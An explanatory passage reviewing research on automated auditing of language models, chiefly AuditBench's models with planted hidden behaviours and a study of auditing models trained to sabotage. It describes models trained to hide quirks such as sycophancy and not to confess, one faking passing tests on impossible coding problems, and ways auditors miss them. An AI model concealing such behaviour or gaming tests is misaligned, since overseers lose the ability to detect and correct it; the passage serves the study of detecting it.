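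In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested automated auditors more widely. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or favouring one country's interests. They trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

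| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

A second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the three best tools. Without that help, these tools did no better than chat alone, partly because the auditor seldom used them well. The auditor never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

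A partial list of behaviours can hinder an auditor, as happened when auditors were given summaries of earlier conversations. The summaries came from a separate testing agent with 106 fixed starting instructions, many about sabotage. With them, the auditor went from 17 to 41 of 64 runs in which it found the models that gave in to users, but from 60 to 37 runs in which it found the models with a strong concern for animal welfare. Auditors that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own as auditors without them.

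Sometimes the auditor failed to interpret the evidence it had. One model hid its failure on impossible coding problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. SAE features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code. SAEs helped in a few cases but gave little benefit overall. Tools that describe activations in words did better, but not as well as the best chat-based tools. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents a newer tool for describing activations in words, which might make such evidence easier to interpret.

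Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Plain-text continuation succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents describing their behaviour. On models that had learned from example conversations, with a penalty for confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. A habit learned from rewards, like the duplicate diary entries in Diplomacy, is probably closer to one learned from example conversations, although the model would not have been trained to hide it.

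Allowing ten guesses makes the success rates look better than they would in practice. If one guess in ten is right, a developer still has to investigate the other nine, some of which may describe real but harmless quirks. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted behaviour, so Sheshadri and colleagues couldn't measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a model without one.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment. Two harmless models are also too few to estimate a false alarm rate, because an auditor that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both of them one time in four.
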